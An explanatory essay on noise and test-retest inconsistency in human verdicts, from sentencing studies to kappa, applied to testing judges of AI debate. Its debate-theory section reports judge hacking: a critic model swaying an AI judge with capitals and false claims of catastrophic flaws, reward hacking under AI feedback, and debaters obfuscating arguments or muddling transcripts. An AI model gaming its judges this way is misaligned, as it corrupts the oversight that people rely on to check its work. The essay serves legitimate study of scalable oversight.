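# Noise and test-retest inconsistency in human verdicts, and what they mean for testing the judges of AI debates

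## What noise in a verdict is and how it is measured

Noise is unwanted variation among verdicts on the same case. AI debate is a method of supervision in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question and a judge picks one. The judge's verdicts are noisy if, for example, he reads a transcript and picks side A, then reads the same transcript some weeks later and picks side B. People who test the method often reword an argument without changing its content and check whether the verdict changes. A single changed verdict doesn't show that the wording mattered, because the judge might have changed sides on an unaltered transcript too.

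Testers need a way to measure how noisy a judge is. Most of the vocabulary for describing noise comes from *Noise: A Flaw in Human Judgment* (2021), by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the business-school professor Olivier Sibony and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. In their sense, a "judge" is anyone who gives a verdict, such as a court judge, a doctor, a person paid to label texts or a reader of debates.

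### Bias, noise and the parts of noise

Suppose five valuers price a house that then sells for 100 thousand dollars, and their estimates are 90, 100, 110, 120 and 130 thousand. On average they are 10 too high, and that average error is their bias. Their estimates also scatter around their own average of 110. The variance, which is the mean of the squared distances from that average, is 200, and its square root, about 14, is the noise. Now square each valuer's error against the sale price and take the mean: the result is 300, which is 10² + 200. The sum works out for any set of numbers, and the book calls it the error equation:

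mean squared error = bias² + noise²

In *Precision in the Face of Noise*, Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes (2024) apply the equation to radiation oncologists, who outline a tumour on a scan before they treat it. Bias is when every doctor's outline misses the same edge, and noise is when the outlines vary around the true edge, some too large and some too small. The equation counts bias and noise equally.

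Random errors can do harm even though they cancel out in the average, because no patient receives the average treatment. *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making* (Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues, 2025), a review of 14 studies of doctors' decisions, gives the example of referrals for coronary angiography, an examination of the heart's arteries. The overall referral rate can look right even when some patients have the examination without needing it and others need it and go without.

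Noise, unlike bias, can be measured without knowing the right answer. Without the sale price, we can't know the valuers' bias, but their scatter is still 14. In *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, Kahneman describes to Nesterak how a noise audit works. An organisation gives one realistic case to a group of people who do interchangeable work, asks each for a precise answer, and looks at the spread. An observer may recognise bias in one decision, as when a firm turns down a candidate because she is a woman, but Kahneman stresses in The Conversation's *Daniel Kahneman on noise* that noise shows up only in a set of judgments.

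System noise is the variation in verdicts among judges who could have been assigned the same case. *Noise*, Sibony and Sunstein's short summary of the book, explains the parts of system noise with two judges at one courthouse who sentence the same ten defendants. One part, level noise, is the variation that comes from some judges being harsher on average than others. In a smaller version of the example, with invented numbers, Judge A gives 8 years for a burglary and 5 for a fraud, while Judge B gives 2 and 3. A's average is 6.5 years and B's is 2.5, so each is 2 years from their joint average, and level noise² is 2² = 4.

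Harshness does not account for all of it, though. The two sentences for the burglary average 5 years, so a judge who was simply 2 years harsher than average would have given 7, and A gave 8. For the fraud, where the average is 4, the same reasoning predicts 6 from A, who gave 5. B's sentences are off by a year too, in the opposite directions. These leftover gaps of one year make a pattern noise² of 1. As a check, the sentences lie 3 years from the average on the burglary and 1 year on the fraud, which gives variances of 9 and 1, with a mean of 5. So:

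system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

A's extra year for the burglar has two possible explanations. Perhaps A regards burglary as especially grave, and would say so again next year. The book's name for a lasting reaction of a particular judge to a particular kind of case is stable pattern noise. Or perhaps A had slept badly, in which case the extra year is occasion noise: variation in one judge's verdicts on the same case at different times. Hence the last equation:

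pattern noise² = stable pattern noise² + occasion noise²

The terms are easy to mix up. The text of Dlugos and colleagues' paper equates pattern noise with one professional's inconsistency over time, but that is occasion noise, which is only one part of pattern noise. Their table of definitions uses the term in the book's sense, as an interaction between judge and case.

A's four-cell table of sentences cannot separate the two explanations, because each judge sentenced each defendant only once. Who judges what, and how often, determines which parts a study can separate.

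| Design | What it measures | What it leaves mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Many judges, one case, one verdict each | System noise on that case | Level, stable pattern and occasion noise |
| One judge, many cases, one verdict each | That judge's average; level noise once other judges have done the same cases | Stable pattern and occasion noise |
| Many judges, many cases, one verdict each | Level noise and pattern noise | Stable pattern and occasion noise |
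| One judge, one case, two or more times | Occasion noise on that case | Nothing, but it gives no information about other judges |

In the last row, the repeat, the same judge sees an unchanged case a second time. It is the only design that isolates occasion noise, and researchers run it far less often than the others. The sentencing study that Sibony and Sunstein cite uses the design in the third row. In that study, two randomly chosen judges differed by 3.5 years when the average sentence was seven years.

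Ward, Jones and Bornmann (2026), in *Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment*, carried out the decomposition on 239,521 ratings that 12,649 experts had given to 193,128 papers on H1 Connect, where specialists recommend biomedical research as good, very good or exceptional. Their first model gave each paper and each judge its own average. Differences in severity between judges accounted for 26% of the variance in ratings, and differences between papers for 18%. They then let each judge weight a paper's attributes differently, with the attributes derived from tags such as "new finding" or "technical advance". In this model, severity and weighting together accounted for 61% of the variance, and papers and journals for 7%. When they shuffled the attributes at random, the share due to weighting fell from 49% to 0.6%, so the model's flexibility cannot have produced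 the 49%.

Even so, the 61% needs careful interpretation. The judges chose the tags themselves, so a judge's "weighting" of novelty also reflects how readily that judge calls a paper novel. They also chose which papers to review, so a judge who recommends only outstanding work will look lenient. The analysis does not use repeated verdicts, so any effect of the judges' moods is part of the unexplained remainder. The study concludes that the problem is noise and not bias, but it tested for only a few biases, including those related to the gender and region of authors and judges. Without a true value for each paper, it could not compute an average error.

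### A verdict as a probability

A debate verdict is a choice between two sides, so its noise can't be measured as a spread in a quantity such as years or dollars. The usual approach is to assign the judge a probability p of choosing side A in a given case. This probability reflects whatever differs from one reading to the next, such as the judge's attention, mood, or memory of a particular paragraph, and doesn't imply that the judge chooses at random.

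Two readings of the same transcript can disagree in two ways. The judge picks A and then B, with probability p(1 − p), or B and then A, with probability (1 − p)p. Adding them gives the flip rate, the share of cases on which two verdicts differ, for a plain repeat:

flip rate of a repeat = 2p(1 − p)

A judge who leans to A nine times in ten (p = 0.9) flips on 18% of repeats. At p = 0.7 the rate is 42%, and at p = 0.5, equivalent to a coin toss, it is 50%. The first figure surprises people because nine to one sounds like a settled opinion. If the debate was at all close, the judge who read it twice was nearly as likely to flip as not, even though the transcript was the same.

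The flip-rate formula fits the error equation, in which mean squared error is bias² plus noise². If side A has the right answer, and a verdict for A scores 1 and a verdict for B scores 0, the average verdict is p. The bias then has size 1 − p, and the variance of the verdicts, which is noise², is p(1 − p), or half the flip rate. At p = 0.7, bias² is 0.09 and noise² is 0.21, which add up to 0.30, the share of wrong verdicts. Repeating cases therefore measures occasion noise² as half the share of verdicts that flip, even if the tester doesn't know which side was right.

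The flip rate of 2p(1 − p) assumes that the second verdict does not depend on the first. A judge who remembers the earlier answer and wants to seem consistent will flip less often. Timing also matters because p may change from day to day. If a judge has p = 0.9 on good days and 0.5 on tired ones, in equal numbers, two verdicts given on randomly chosen days will differ 42% of the time, since the average p is 0.7. Two verdicts given on the same day will differ only 34% of the time, the average of 18% and 50%. Repeats within one session therefore understate the noise that a judge would show over weeks, even when memory plays no part.

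Dlugos and colleagues describe a study in which Rutkow and colleagues asked surgeons for their opinions on 19 test cases, then asked again later about the same cases. The share of answers that changed varied by case. It was under 10% on 2 cases, 10 to 19% on 5, 20 to 29% on 8, 30 to 39% on 3, and more than 40% on 1. If all the surgeons had the same p, a flip rate of 25% would mean that p was about 0.85. But the rate would also be 25% if half of them were certain and the other half perfectly undecided. A flip rate that pools many judges is an average, so many different mixtures of firm and wavering judges can produce the same figure.

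For yes/no verdicts, it follows from arithmetic that noise peaks at p = 0.5. People show a similar pattern when they state probabilities as numbers. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (2024) cites work by Sundh and colleagues in which repeated estimates of the same event varied more near 0.5 than near 0 or 1. Hard cases should therefore be noisy, and a set of transcripts chosen for being close will have a high flip rate even when the wording stays the same.

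For two different judges with probabilities p₁ and p₂ on the same case, the same counting gives

rate of disagreement = p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁)

With p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.3, the two judges disagree 66% of the time. This rate equals the average of their own flip rates plus (p₁ − p₂)². The judges flip on 18% and 42% of repeats, which average to 30%, and the squared gap adds 36%. The 30% is occasion noise, which would remain if each judge were paired with a copy of himself. The 36% comes from a lasting difference between the judges, and a tester cannot tell from one case whether it is level noise or stable pattern noise. A study that gives each transcript to two people, once each, can measure only the combined 66%.

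The formula for two judges also applies to one judge who reads a transcript and then a reworded version of it, with p₂ as the probability after the rewording. If the rewording moves p from 0.7 to 0.6, the expected flip rate rises only from 42% to 46%. Testers of AI judges therefore subtract the flip rate under a plain repeat from the rate under an edit and call the difference the excess.

### Agreement, kappa and alpha

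The tester observes only verdicts, never p. The simplest way to summarise two sets of verdicts is percent agreement, the share of cases on which they match, which equals one minus the flip rate. Researchers who study text labelling distinguish inter-annotator agreement, between different people who label the same items, from intra-annotator agreement, between the labels one person gives the same items at different times. *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2025) treats inter-annotator agreement as a measure of reliability and intra-annotator agreement as a measure of stability.

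Percent agreement has a well-known defect. Two judges who hardly ever choose B will agree on most cases whether or not they read them. Cohen's kappa, after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this by asking how far the observed agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance, and it can fall below 0. Suppose two judges read 100 transcripts. Both say A on 85, both say B on 5, and they split on the other 10. They agree 90% of the time, and each says A 90% of the time. If their verdicts were independent, they would both say A on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of cases and both say B on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so chance agreement is 82%. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. If each judge had said A half the time, chance agreement would have been 50%, and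 the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80. The lower value reflects the judges' poor agreement on B, since each chose it ten times but they chose it together only five times.

The same correction applies to one judge's repeats, and it can distinguish judges with the same flip rate. Suppose one judge has p = 0.9 on half the cases and p = 0.1 on the other half, and a second judge has p = 0.9 on every case. Both flip on 18% of repeats. The first judge says A half the time overall, so chance disagreement is 50% and kappa is 0.64. The second says A 90% of the time regardless of the transcript, so chance disagreement is 18% and kappa is 0. In general, if m is a judge's average p over the cases, kappa on repeats equals the variance of p across cases divided by m(1 − m). This is the fraction of the variation in verdicts that comes from differences between the cases.

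Ward and colleagues make the same comparison when they set the variance due to judges beside the variance due to papers. They point out that disagreement alone does not mean a system has failed, because the ranking of the papers will hold if the papers differ widely in quality and the judges differ slightly in their assessments. So kappa depends on the cases as well as the judges. Close debates all have p near 0.5, so p varies little between them, and a judge's kappa will be lower on them even if the judge's habits have not changed. Comparisons between a kappa from hard transcripts and one from easy transcripts therefore need caution.

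Kappa in its basic form handles two sets of verdicts. Where there are more judges, or where some judges skipped some cases, researchers often use Krippendorff's alpha, after the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff. It starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha can also weight disagreements by size. On an ordered scale like H1 Connect's, a split between "good" and "exceptional" can count for more than a split between "good" and "very good", whereas basic kappa counts both the same. With two judges and two possible verdicts, alpha and kappa are close as long as the judges choose A at about the same rate as each other.

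### Agreement, accuracy and legitimate disagreement

None of these measures takes the right answer into account. The formula 2p(1 − p) gives the same result when p and 1 − p are swapped, so an 18% flip rate is expected both from a judge who is right 90% of the time and from one who is wrong 90% of the time. If a judge's verdicts on repeats are independent and differ 42% of the time, the judge must be right on between 30% and 70% of cases, but the flip rate doesn't show where in that range. Two judges can agree on every transcript because both follow the evidence or because both are persuaded by the more fluent speaker, and the second possibility is a serious one in a debate where one side argues for a falsehood.

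Treating noisy human verdicts as the truth causes trouble of its own when researchers use them to score an AI system. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) works this out for people who mark a model's answers as correct or incorrect. Let θ be the share of answers that really are correct, s the probability that a person accepts a correct answer, and a the probability that a person accepts an incorrect one. The share that people mark as correct is then

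r = sθ + a(1 − θ)

With θ = 0.9, s = 0.9 and a = 0.1, the model's score r is 0.82. The human markers wrongly reject 10% of correct answers and wrongly accept 10% of incorrect ones, but the score falls eight points below the true share because there are many more correct answers than incorrect ones. Collecting more verdicts will not close the gap, because noise in the individual verdicts biases the score. A researcher who knows s and a can solve for the true share, θ = (r − a)/(s − a), provided that s and a differ. Finding s and a requires some cases with known answers.

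Some variation is not error. The book's definition of noise covers only unwanted variation. In his interview with Nesterak, Kahneman explains that he has in mind organisations that want to speak with one voice, and that he would not want all film reviewers to be identical. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) separates error from other variation in a statistical model of people who rate texts. The model gives each rater a stable set of answers that the rater would accept, treats departures from that set as error, and assumes that everyone has the same error rate. Two raters with different stable sets can therefore disagree without either making a mistake.

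Abercrombie and colleagues propose to separate the two kinds of variation by measuring how often annotators agree with each other and how often each repeats their own labels. Annotators who disagree with one another but repeat their own labels probably hold different and perhaps equally valid views. If they also fail to repeat their own labels, the item is ambiguous or difficult, or the annotators were careless. The reasoning is appealing, but when two trained readers sorted the items into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward, they found it hard to agree on the categories, and the categories did not explain the agreement rates.

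Whether disagreement between judges counts as noise depends on the question the two AI systems are debating. If the question has a settled answer, such as a fact stated in a document the judges cannot see, then at least one of two disagreeing judges is wrong, even if both were reasonable. If the question is whether a policy is fair, judges may differ for good reasons, and a tester who counted every disagreement as noise would overstate the noise. This is less of a problem when the same judge gives a verdict on the same debate twice, weeks apart, because the judge applies the same values both times, unless they have learned something or changed their mind in between.

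## Why debate theory treats random error and sensitivity to wording differently

Theorists of AI debate allow for a noisy judge from the start. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, writes the human as a function. Geoffrey Irving is one of the researchers who proposed debate in 2018, and scalable oversight is the supervision of AI systems on tasks too hard for people to check directly. The function is

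H: X → ΔY

X is the set of questions, Y is the set of possible answers, and ΔY is the set of probability distributions over those answers. Each question x has a distribution of human answers, H(x), and each verdict is one draw from it. If the only possible answers are side A and side B, the judge's p fully specifies H(x).

Rewording an argument in a transcript x gives a different member of X, x′. Noise is the spread of verdicts drawn from H(x), while sensitivity to rewording is the difference between H(x) and H(x′).

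The human is one part of a larger procedure, M, which breaks a hard question into a tree of smaller ones and puts the smallest to people. M is too large to run in full, so debate serves as a shortcut to its answer. Irving's theory requires that M's answer be safe, given the humans it relies on. Because M can only ask people questions, it must handle random and systematic errors differently. If people's answers are noisy, M can ask the same question repeatedly. If people are systematically wrong about a question, repetition returns the same mistake, so M has to reach the answer through other questions. Irving thinks this is a demanding requirement, and he expects that in practice designers will have a procedure that might be safe if human errors were all random but isn't safe with real people.

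### What a majority vote can repair

Suppose each verdict on a transcript is right with probability 0.7, independently of the others. A single verdict is then wrong 30% of the time, a majority vote of three is wrong 22% of the time, and a majority vote of 11 is wrong about 8% of the time. The error rate approaches zero as the panel grows.

This result depends on the judges' errors being independent. Suppose that half of all judges have p = 0.9 on this transcript and the other half have p = 0.5, because something in the subject confuses them, so the average is still 0.7. The majority verdict of eleven judges drawn at random is wrong 8% of the time, as before. If one randomly drawn judge reads the transcript 11 times, with no memory of earlier readings, his majority verdict is wrong about 25% of the time: almost never if he is from the first half, and half the time if he is from the second.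 Repeats average out his occasion noise but not his stable pattern noise.

Whether an error counts as random depends on what H stands for. Lasting differences between people are part of the noise if H is a pool of people, where a bigger panel removes them, but they are systematic if H is one person. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, leaves this open in its sketch of a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe) for debate, where the human judgement may be an average or a sample of several judges.

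Adding judges to a panel doesn't correct for a wording that misleads all of them. If a clever phrase lowers every judge's chance of being right from 0.7 to 0.4, a single verdict is wrong 60% of the time, and a majority vote of 11 judges is wrong 75% of the time. A phrase that leaves the judges better than chance can still do damage while barely changing the flip rate. If it lowers each judge's chance of being right from 0.7 to 0.6, the 11-judge panel's error rate rises from 8% to 25%.

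Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) study what they call judge hacking, in which debaters exploit judges' systematic errors. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Voudouris and colleagues show that such errors could let a dishonest debater win, and propose diverse juries as a possible remedy. Carro and colleagues tested part of this with panels of AI judges. When all the judges were copies of one model and the researchers had instructed most of them to hold the same false belief, majority voting preserved the error, and panels of seven did no better than panels of three. Because the researchers planted the belief, the result doesn't show how often human jurors share a bias. In the same study's experiments with people, voting raised accuracy when votes were weighted in proportion to confidence.

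### Debaters who choose the words

A misleading phrase matters more in debate than it would if it appeared by accident, because the wording comes from two AI systems whose training rewards them for winning.

Take a judge whose attention lapses, so that with probability e he gives the opposite of the verdict he would have given with full attention. If an argument would win with probability w before an attentive judge, it now wins with probability

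w(1 − e) + (1 − w)e = e + (1 − 2e)w

As long as e is below one half, this rises with w. At e = 0.2, an argument that would have won 80% of the time wins 68%, and one that would have won 60% wins 56%. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 12, so a training process would need about three times as many verdicts to detect it, but the better argument still wins more often. Such lapses lower an honest debater's chance of winning, by 12 points in the first case, but they give neither debater a reason to prefer one phrasing to another, and neither can make the judge lapse when it would help them.

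Suppose that different wordings of one argument shift the judge's probability by amounts that follow a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. A tester who picks rewordings at random will find small shifts in both directions that cancel out. A debater who can try 20 wordings and keep the most effective one gains about 9 points on average, which is nearly the shift that tripled the panel's error. With 100 wordings, the expected gain is about 12 or 13 points. Training that rewards wins will select the effective wordings even if the debater doesn't understand the judge.

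*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) similarly argues that when AI systems do research, optimisation pressure leaves the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to catch. This can happen without intent to deceive, because any process that keeps the work that passes review also keeps the errors that reviewers miss.

The clearest evidence comes from AI judges. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, by Brown-Cohen and Kenton, describes Google DeepMind experiments on reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge's verdicts serve as the training reward. When a single model wrote solutions to mathematics problems and the judge graded them, the reward kept climbing even after true accuracy peaked and began to fall. When a second model criticised the solutions, accuracy levelled off at a higher peak, closing about 45% of the gap between training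 on the judge's rewards alone and training on the correct answers. But the critic also learned to sway the judge by writing in bold and capitals and insisting that the solution contained a catastrophic flaw. The researchers had to limit the length of the critic's visible output because accuracy collapsed in preliminary runs without the limit. In the full paper of the same title (2026), they call judge hacking the default outcome of debate training unless something restricts the players.

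Bold type and capitals add nothing to an argument's content, so a judge who responds to them is sensitive to rewording in the strict sense. This evidence comes from AI judges marking competition mathematics, though, and people may well ignore capital letters but be swayed by something else. Brown-Cohen and Kenton hypothesise that strong optimisation will find flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent.

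Debaters can also influence noise. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) points out that a losing player may complicate a debate on purpose to make the outcome more variable, as people do in the board game Go. In the formula above, a debater whose argument would otherwise win 20% of the time wins 32% when e is 0.2. If she can muddle the transcript until e is 0.4, she wins 44%. Strictly, she does this by changing the text and thereby H(x), so a tester could detect it as sensitivity to wording by comparing the muddled transcript with a clear one of the same content. A tester who only had the muddled transcript judged repeatedly would find noise and might blame the judge.

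In a comment on Irving's post, RogerDearnaley asks for a richer theory of human error for much this reason. People make more mistakes when they are ill, tired, rushed or manipulated. He argues that some of these conditions produce mostly random errors, while manipulation can produce errors in a predictable direction.

### Errors on an unknown fraction of questions

If averaging can't remove systematic errors, a theory of debate has to assume something about how common they are. Irving suggests assuming that H is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from a distribution μ, and that nobody knows which ones. He would deal separately with questions H is known to get wrong.

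He then changes the rules to make the debate safe under this assumption. One debater, Alice, argues that a statement is true, and the other, Bob, tries to refute her. Bob may choose a classifier R that marks at most a fraction ε of the questions in μ. Whenever the procedure asks the human a marked question, Bob may replace the answer with any he likes. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that survives an ε-fraction of errors. Suppose ε is 1% and her whole case rests on one question. Bob marks that question and answers it himself, and Alice loses even if she was right. She needs an argument with enough independent support that Bob can't defeat it by changing the answers he is allowed to change.

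A classifier over all possible questions is too large for Bob to write down, so Irving suggests freezing a copy of Bob, called Cliff, after the debaters have seen the topic. Anyone can then ask Cliff whether he would reject a given question, and use samples from μ to check that he doesn't reject too many. Cliff would have to work out a great deal in advance, and Irving doesn't know how to build him up step by step as the debate proceeds.

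The larger difficulty is that μ could describe either the questions people ordinarily face or the questions trained debaters end up asking them. Designers can always observe the second distribution in the debaters' behaviour, but they may not know the first, and the two can be very different. If people are right about 99% of ordinary questions, debaters might still learn to ask only questions from the remaining 1%, and the judges would then be wrong every time. Similarly, a misleading phrase may be rare in ordinary prose but appear in every transcript after training. An experiment that finds little effect from rewording ordinary arguments therefore covers only the less worrying distribution. Carro and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their own experiments, where debaters argued for assigned statements and the results concern average cases. Voudouris, Witte and Akata, by contrast,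 hold that what matters is the worst claim an adversary can reach.

Wei Dai, another commenter on Irving's post, asks how anyone could verify ε by experiment when many of the questions people would have to answer have no known right answer. Irving replies that in some cases larger teams with more expertise and time will give better answers, and that comparing these with ordinary answers gives some information about ε if μ is known, though μ is hard to determine. Otherwise, he says, designers can raise ε until the system stops making progress on the work they need, then lower it a little. He admits that this option "isn't amazing".

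The first method detects only errors that extra effort corrects. If a phrase misleads both the expert team and the hurried reader, they will agree, and the estimate of ε will be too low. The second method finds the largest allowance for error that is practical for developers without measuring human error, so people may make more errors than it allows for. Repeated verdicts can't make up for these limits, because a judge can give the same wrong verdict every time.

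Dai also questions how many arguments would survive Bob's rule. The human answers relevant to a particular question may be a tiny part of μ, so Bob could mark them all. Dai's objection depends on Bob choosing the classifier after seeing the question, as he does in Irving's version with Cliff. Irving doesn't address this point in his reply.

### Stability of an argument

Debate theory also has an assumption called stability, which is easy to confuse with a judge's steadiness under rewording. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, which aims to stop debaters from winning with obfuscated arguments. In an obfuscated argument, a debater splits a question into subclaims, at least one of them false, so that neither side can find a false one. The paper's example is the product of two large primes. A quick test proves that the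 number is not prime, but a dishonest debater can divide the possible factors into intervals and claim that each interval contains none. To show which claim is false, the opponent would have to find a factor, and no known method does that efficiently.

In their protocol, a prover breaks the question into subclaims, and an estimator only has to give each one a probability. The prover then picks one subclaim to continue with and says whether its probability is too high or too low. After several rounds, a human judges one small claim directly. If neither player can locate the flaw, the estimator can spread his doubt evenly over the subclaims, leaving the prover no error to point to.

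The drawback is that an estimator can also defeat a true argument by lowering many probabilities slightly, which is why the theory assumes that the argument is stable. Suppose each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, and the errors are arranged to do as much harm as possible. The argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion then changes with probability at most ρε. Here ε is the probability of error in one answer, whereas in Irving's post it is a fraction of questions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate stability with the claim that most studies support a drug, when two thirds of them do. Overturning a sixth of all studies, which is a quarter of the favourable ones, is just enough to remove the majority. If that quarter is chosen at random, each favourable study is overturned with probability 1/4 and the conclusion changes with probability 1, so ρ is 4. A chain of ten steps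 that must all hold is more fragile. If the errors never coincide, the conclusion fails with probability 10ε, so ρ is 10. With ε at 5%, the conclusion about the drug changes at most 20% of the time, while the chain can fail 50% of the time.

The protocol needs the stability assumption to be useful, but not to be safe. Without it, an honest estimator can still beat a dishonest prover on average, but the protocol will also reject some true arguments. With it, an honest prover's expected reward is at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the depth of the tree of subclaims. At a depth of 3, this minimum is 1/256 for ρ = 4 and 1/10,000 for ρ = 10. Noise in the rewards could easily hide a margin that small during training.

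A July 2026 revision changed the definition to use each subclaim's own probability, because the conditional probabilities in an earlier version had led to an error in the main theorem. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, an unreviewed forum post, addresses a different weakness in the original version, which relied for stability on a majority vote over several pieces of evidence for each subclaim. The vote assumed that the pieces were independent, and no question to the human judge can confirm that. The panel of 11 has the same problem with its judges.

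Stability describes how the answers to subclaims combine into a conclusion, regardless of how the subclaims are worded. In this paper, the human at the bottom of the tree is a fixed function that always returns the correct yes or no, unaffected by noise or phrasing. A very stable argument can therefore still fail if a phrase repeated throughout the transcript misled people about every subclaim. Then ε is no longer small, and a bound of 4ε rules nothing out once ε exceeds 1/4. Even a judge whom no phrasing can sway may face an unstable argument, which collapses if one probability changes slightly. Stability limits the effect of rewording on the conclusion only when rewording changes the answers to subclaims by a small amount.

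UK AISI's safety case sketch lists stability, meaning insensitivity to small variations in input probabilities, separately from the assumption of good human input. UK AISI's research agenda *Cognitive Science* defines stability more loosely, as the requirement that small changes in inputs shouldn't produce drastically different outputs, and it calls for experiments on how small perturbations affect oversight protocols with human subjects. Such experiments could change the probabilities attached to subclaims or the words debaters use to state those subclaims. Only changing the probabilities would test the theorem's stability assumption. Changing the words would measure the judge's sensitivity to rewording, and would need repeats with unchanged wording for comparison.

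## Sentencing and insurance: different judges given the same case

Some of the best early measurements of how much judges disagree about the same case come from American federal courts. In the 1970s federal judges had wide freedom in choosing sentences, and critics complained that the punishment depended on which judge heard the case. Court records couldn't settle this because each defendant came before only one judge, and a heavier sentence could reflect either a harsher judge or a worse crime. Researchers therefore gave many judges the same files.

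### Fifty judges and thirty files

Partridge and Eldridge (1974), in *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study*, worked with 50 trial judges in New York, Connecticut and Vermont. Over six weeks the judges received 30 presentence reports, the files on a convicted person that probation officers write for the court, and sent back a sentence for each. The first 20 were real reports with names and places changed, and the researchers chose them to resemble the courts' ordinary business. Judges who had sentenced the real defendant skipped that case. Here are five of the 20 cases, leaving out fines:

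| Offence | Harshest sentence | Median | Most lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion and racketeering | 20 years' prison | 10 years' prison | 3 years' prison |
| Bank robbery | 18 years' prison | 10 years' prison | 5 years' prison |
| Theft from interstate commerce | 7½ years' prison | 3 years' prison | 4 years' probation |
| Income tax offence | 3 years' prison | 1 year's prison | 3 months' prison |
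| Transporting stolen securities | 3 years' prison | 3 years' probation | 1 year's probation |

In 16 of the 20 cases the judges disagreed about whether the defendant should go to prison. In the other four they all chose prison. Even without the five harshest and five most lenient sentences in each case, the judges still disagreed about prison in 12 cases, so a few unusual judges can't explain the disagreement.

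These were sentences on paper, and judges may take less care when nobody goes to prison. Partridge and Eldridge thought this might exaggerate the disagreement, but probably not by much. They found much the same spread when they looked only at eight offences that nearly all the judges knew well, and again when they looked at how the 32 most experienced judges had sentenced those eight. The experiment also removed one source of variation that real defendants face, since different probation officers may describe the same facts differently. Time served would have varied less than the sentences did. In the extortion case, sentences ranged from 3 to 20 years, but the time before a prisoner could apply for parole ranged from 1 year to 6⅔ years.

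Partridge and Eldridge tested whether some judges were generally harsher than others by ranking them from 1 (harshest) to 50 in each of 13 cases that nearly all of them had sentenced. They used ranks because there is no agreed way to convert fines into prison time. Only two judges were consistently severe, and one was consistently lenient. Another gave the most lenient sentence in one case and the second harshest in a different one. By a rough calculation from the published average ranks, a judge's general severity accounts for less than a fifth of the variance in ranks, compared with about 8% if the ranks had been assigned at random. So level noise was real but small, and most of the disagreement was pattern noise, meaning that judges' relative severity changed from case to case.

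The last ten files tested something closer to a rewording, with half the judges receiving each of two versions that differed in one respect. In one case, half the judges read a probation officer's recommendation of three years' imprisonment and the other half read the same report without it. Judges who saw a recommendation chose the recommended sentence somewhat more often than judges who did not, but the difference was not statistically significant. With about 25 judges in each group, though, the researchers' test generally needed a gap of around 40 percentage points to reach significance. A recommendation that swayed a fifth of the judges would probably have gone undetected, because the judges already differed so much.

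### A national survey in numbers

*Sentence Decisionmaking* (Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues, 1981) extended the method to judges across the country. In autumn 1979 interviewers visited 264 federal judges in their offices and showed them 16 cards, each describing a bank robber or a fraudster. The analysis covers 208 of them. Each card listed seven facts, such as the offender's age and record, whether he had pleaded guilty, and how much money was involved, whereas the earlier study used full reports. Each fact took one of two extreme values, and the researchers balanced the combinations to separate the effect of each fact. The average prison term was seven years.

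They then divided the variance in sentences into three shares: differences between cases, differences between judges' average sentences, and the interaction between judge and case, meaning that particular judges reacted to particular cases in their own way.

| Part of the sentence | Cases | Judges | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to imprison | 37% | 10% | 53% |
| Length of prison term | 45% | 21% | 34% |
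| Length of supervision | 1% | 55% | 44% |
| Fine | 4% | 38% | 58% |

The facts of the case explain less than half of the variance in prison terms and almost none of the variance in fines and supervision. The top row is closest to a debate verdict because it covers a yes/no choice. Judges' general severity matters little there, partly because a yes/no answer hides it. A harsh judge and a mild one both say yes to a violent robber with four convictions.

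For prison terms, more than a third of the interaction (11.7 of the 34 points) comes from judges weighing bank robbery against fraud differently, and another 4.8 points come from differences in the weight they gave to a criminal record. Clancy and colleagues also asked judges what they wanted each sentence to achieve, such as deterring others or rehabilitating the offender. A majority named the same goal in only three of the 16 cases.

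In their 2021 book, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein reanalysed this survey and put level noise at about 2.4 years, pattern noise at about 2.4 and system noise at about 3.4. These figures fit the decomposition, since √(2.4² + 2.4²) ≈ 3.4.

The original table gives larger figures, however. Its sum of squares (the total of the squared deviations) is 23,916 for judges and 37,985 for the interaction between judge and case. Dividing these by the 3,328 sentences (208 judges × 16 cases) gives a level noise² of 7.2 and a pattern noise² of 11.4. Level noise is therefore 2.7 years, pattern noise 3.4 and system noise 4.3. The reason the book's figures are lower isn't clear from the published table. In both sets of figures, pattern noise is at least as large as level noise, and system noise is between about half and two thirds of the average sentence.

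The book is right to count the whole interaction share as pattern noise, because all of it comes from pairings of judge and case. Clancy and colleagues describe the share as including the way facts about a case combine with one another, which wouldn't be noise. But the sums in their table imply that the share for cases rests on 15 independent comparisons, which are enough to capture every difference between the 16 cards, including those that come from combinations of facts.

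### The price of the same risk

Critics suspected inconsistency in the courts, but Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues (2016), in a *Harvard Business Review* article on noise, describe a financial firm that discovered its own by accident. A longtime customer mistakenly sent the same application to two of the firm's offices and received very different quotes, although the employees were supposed to follow the same guidelines.

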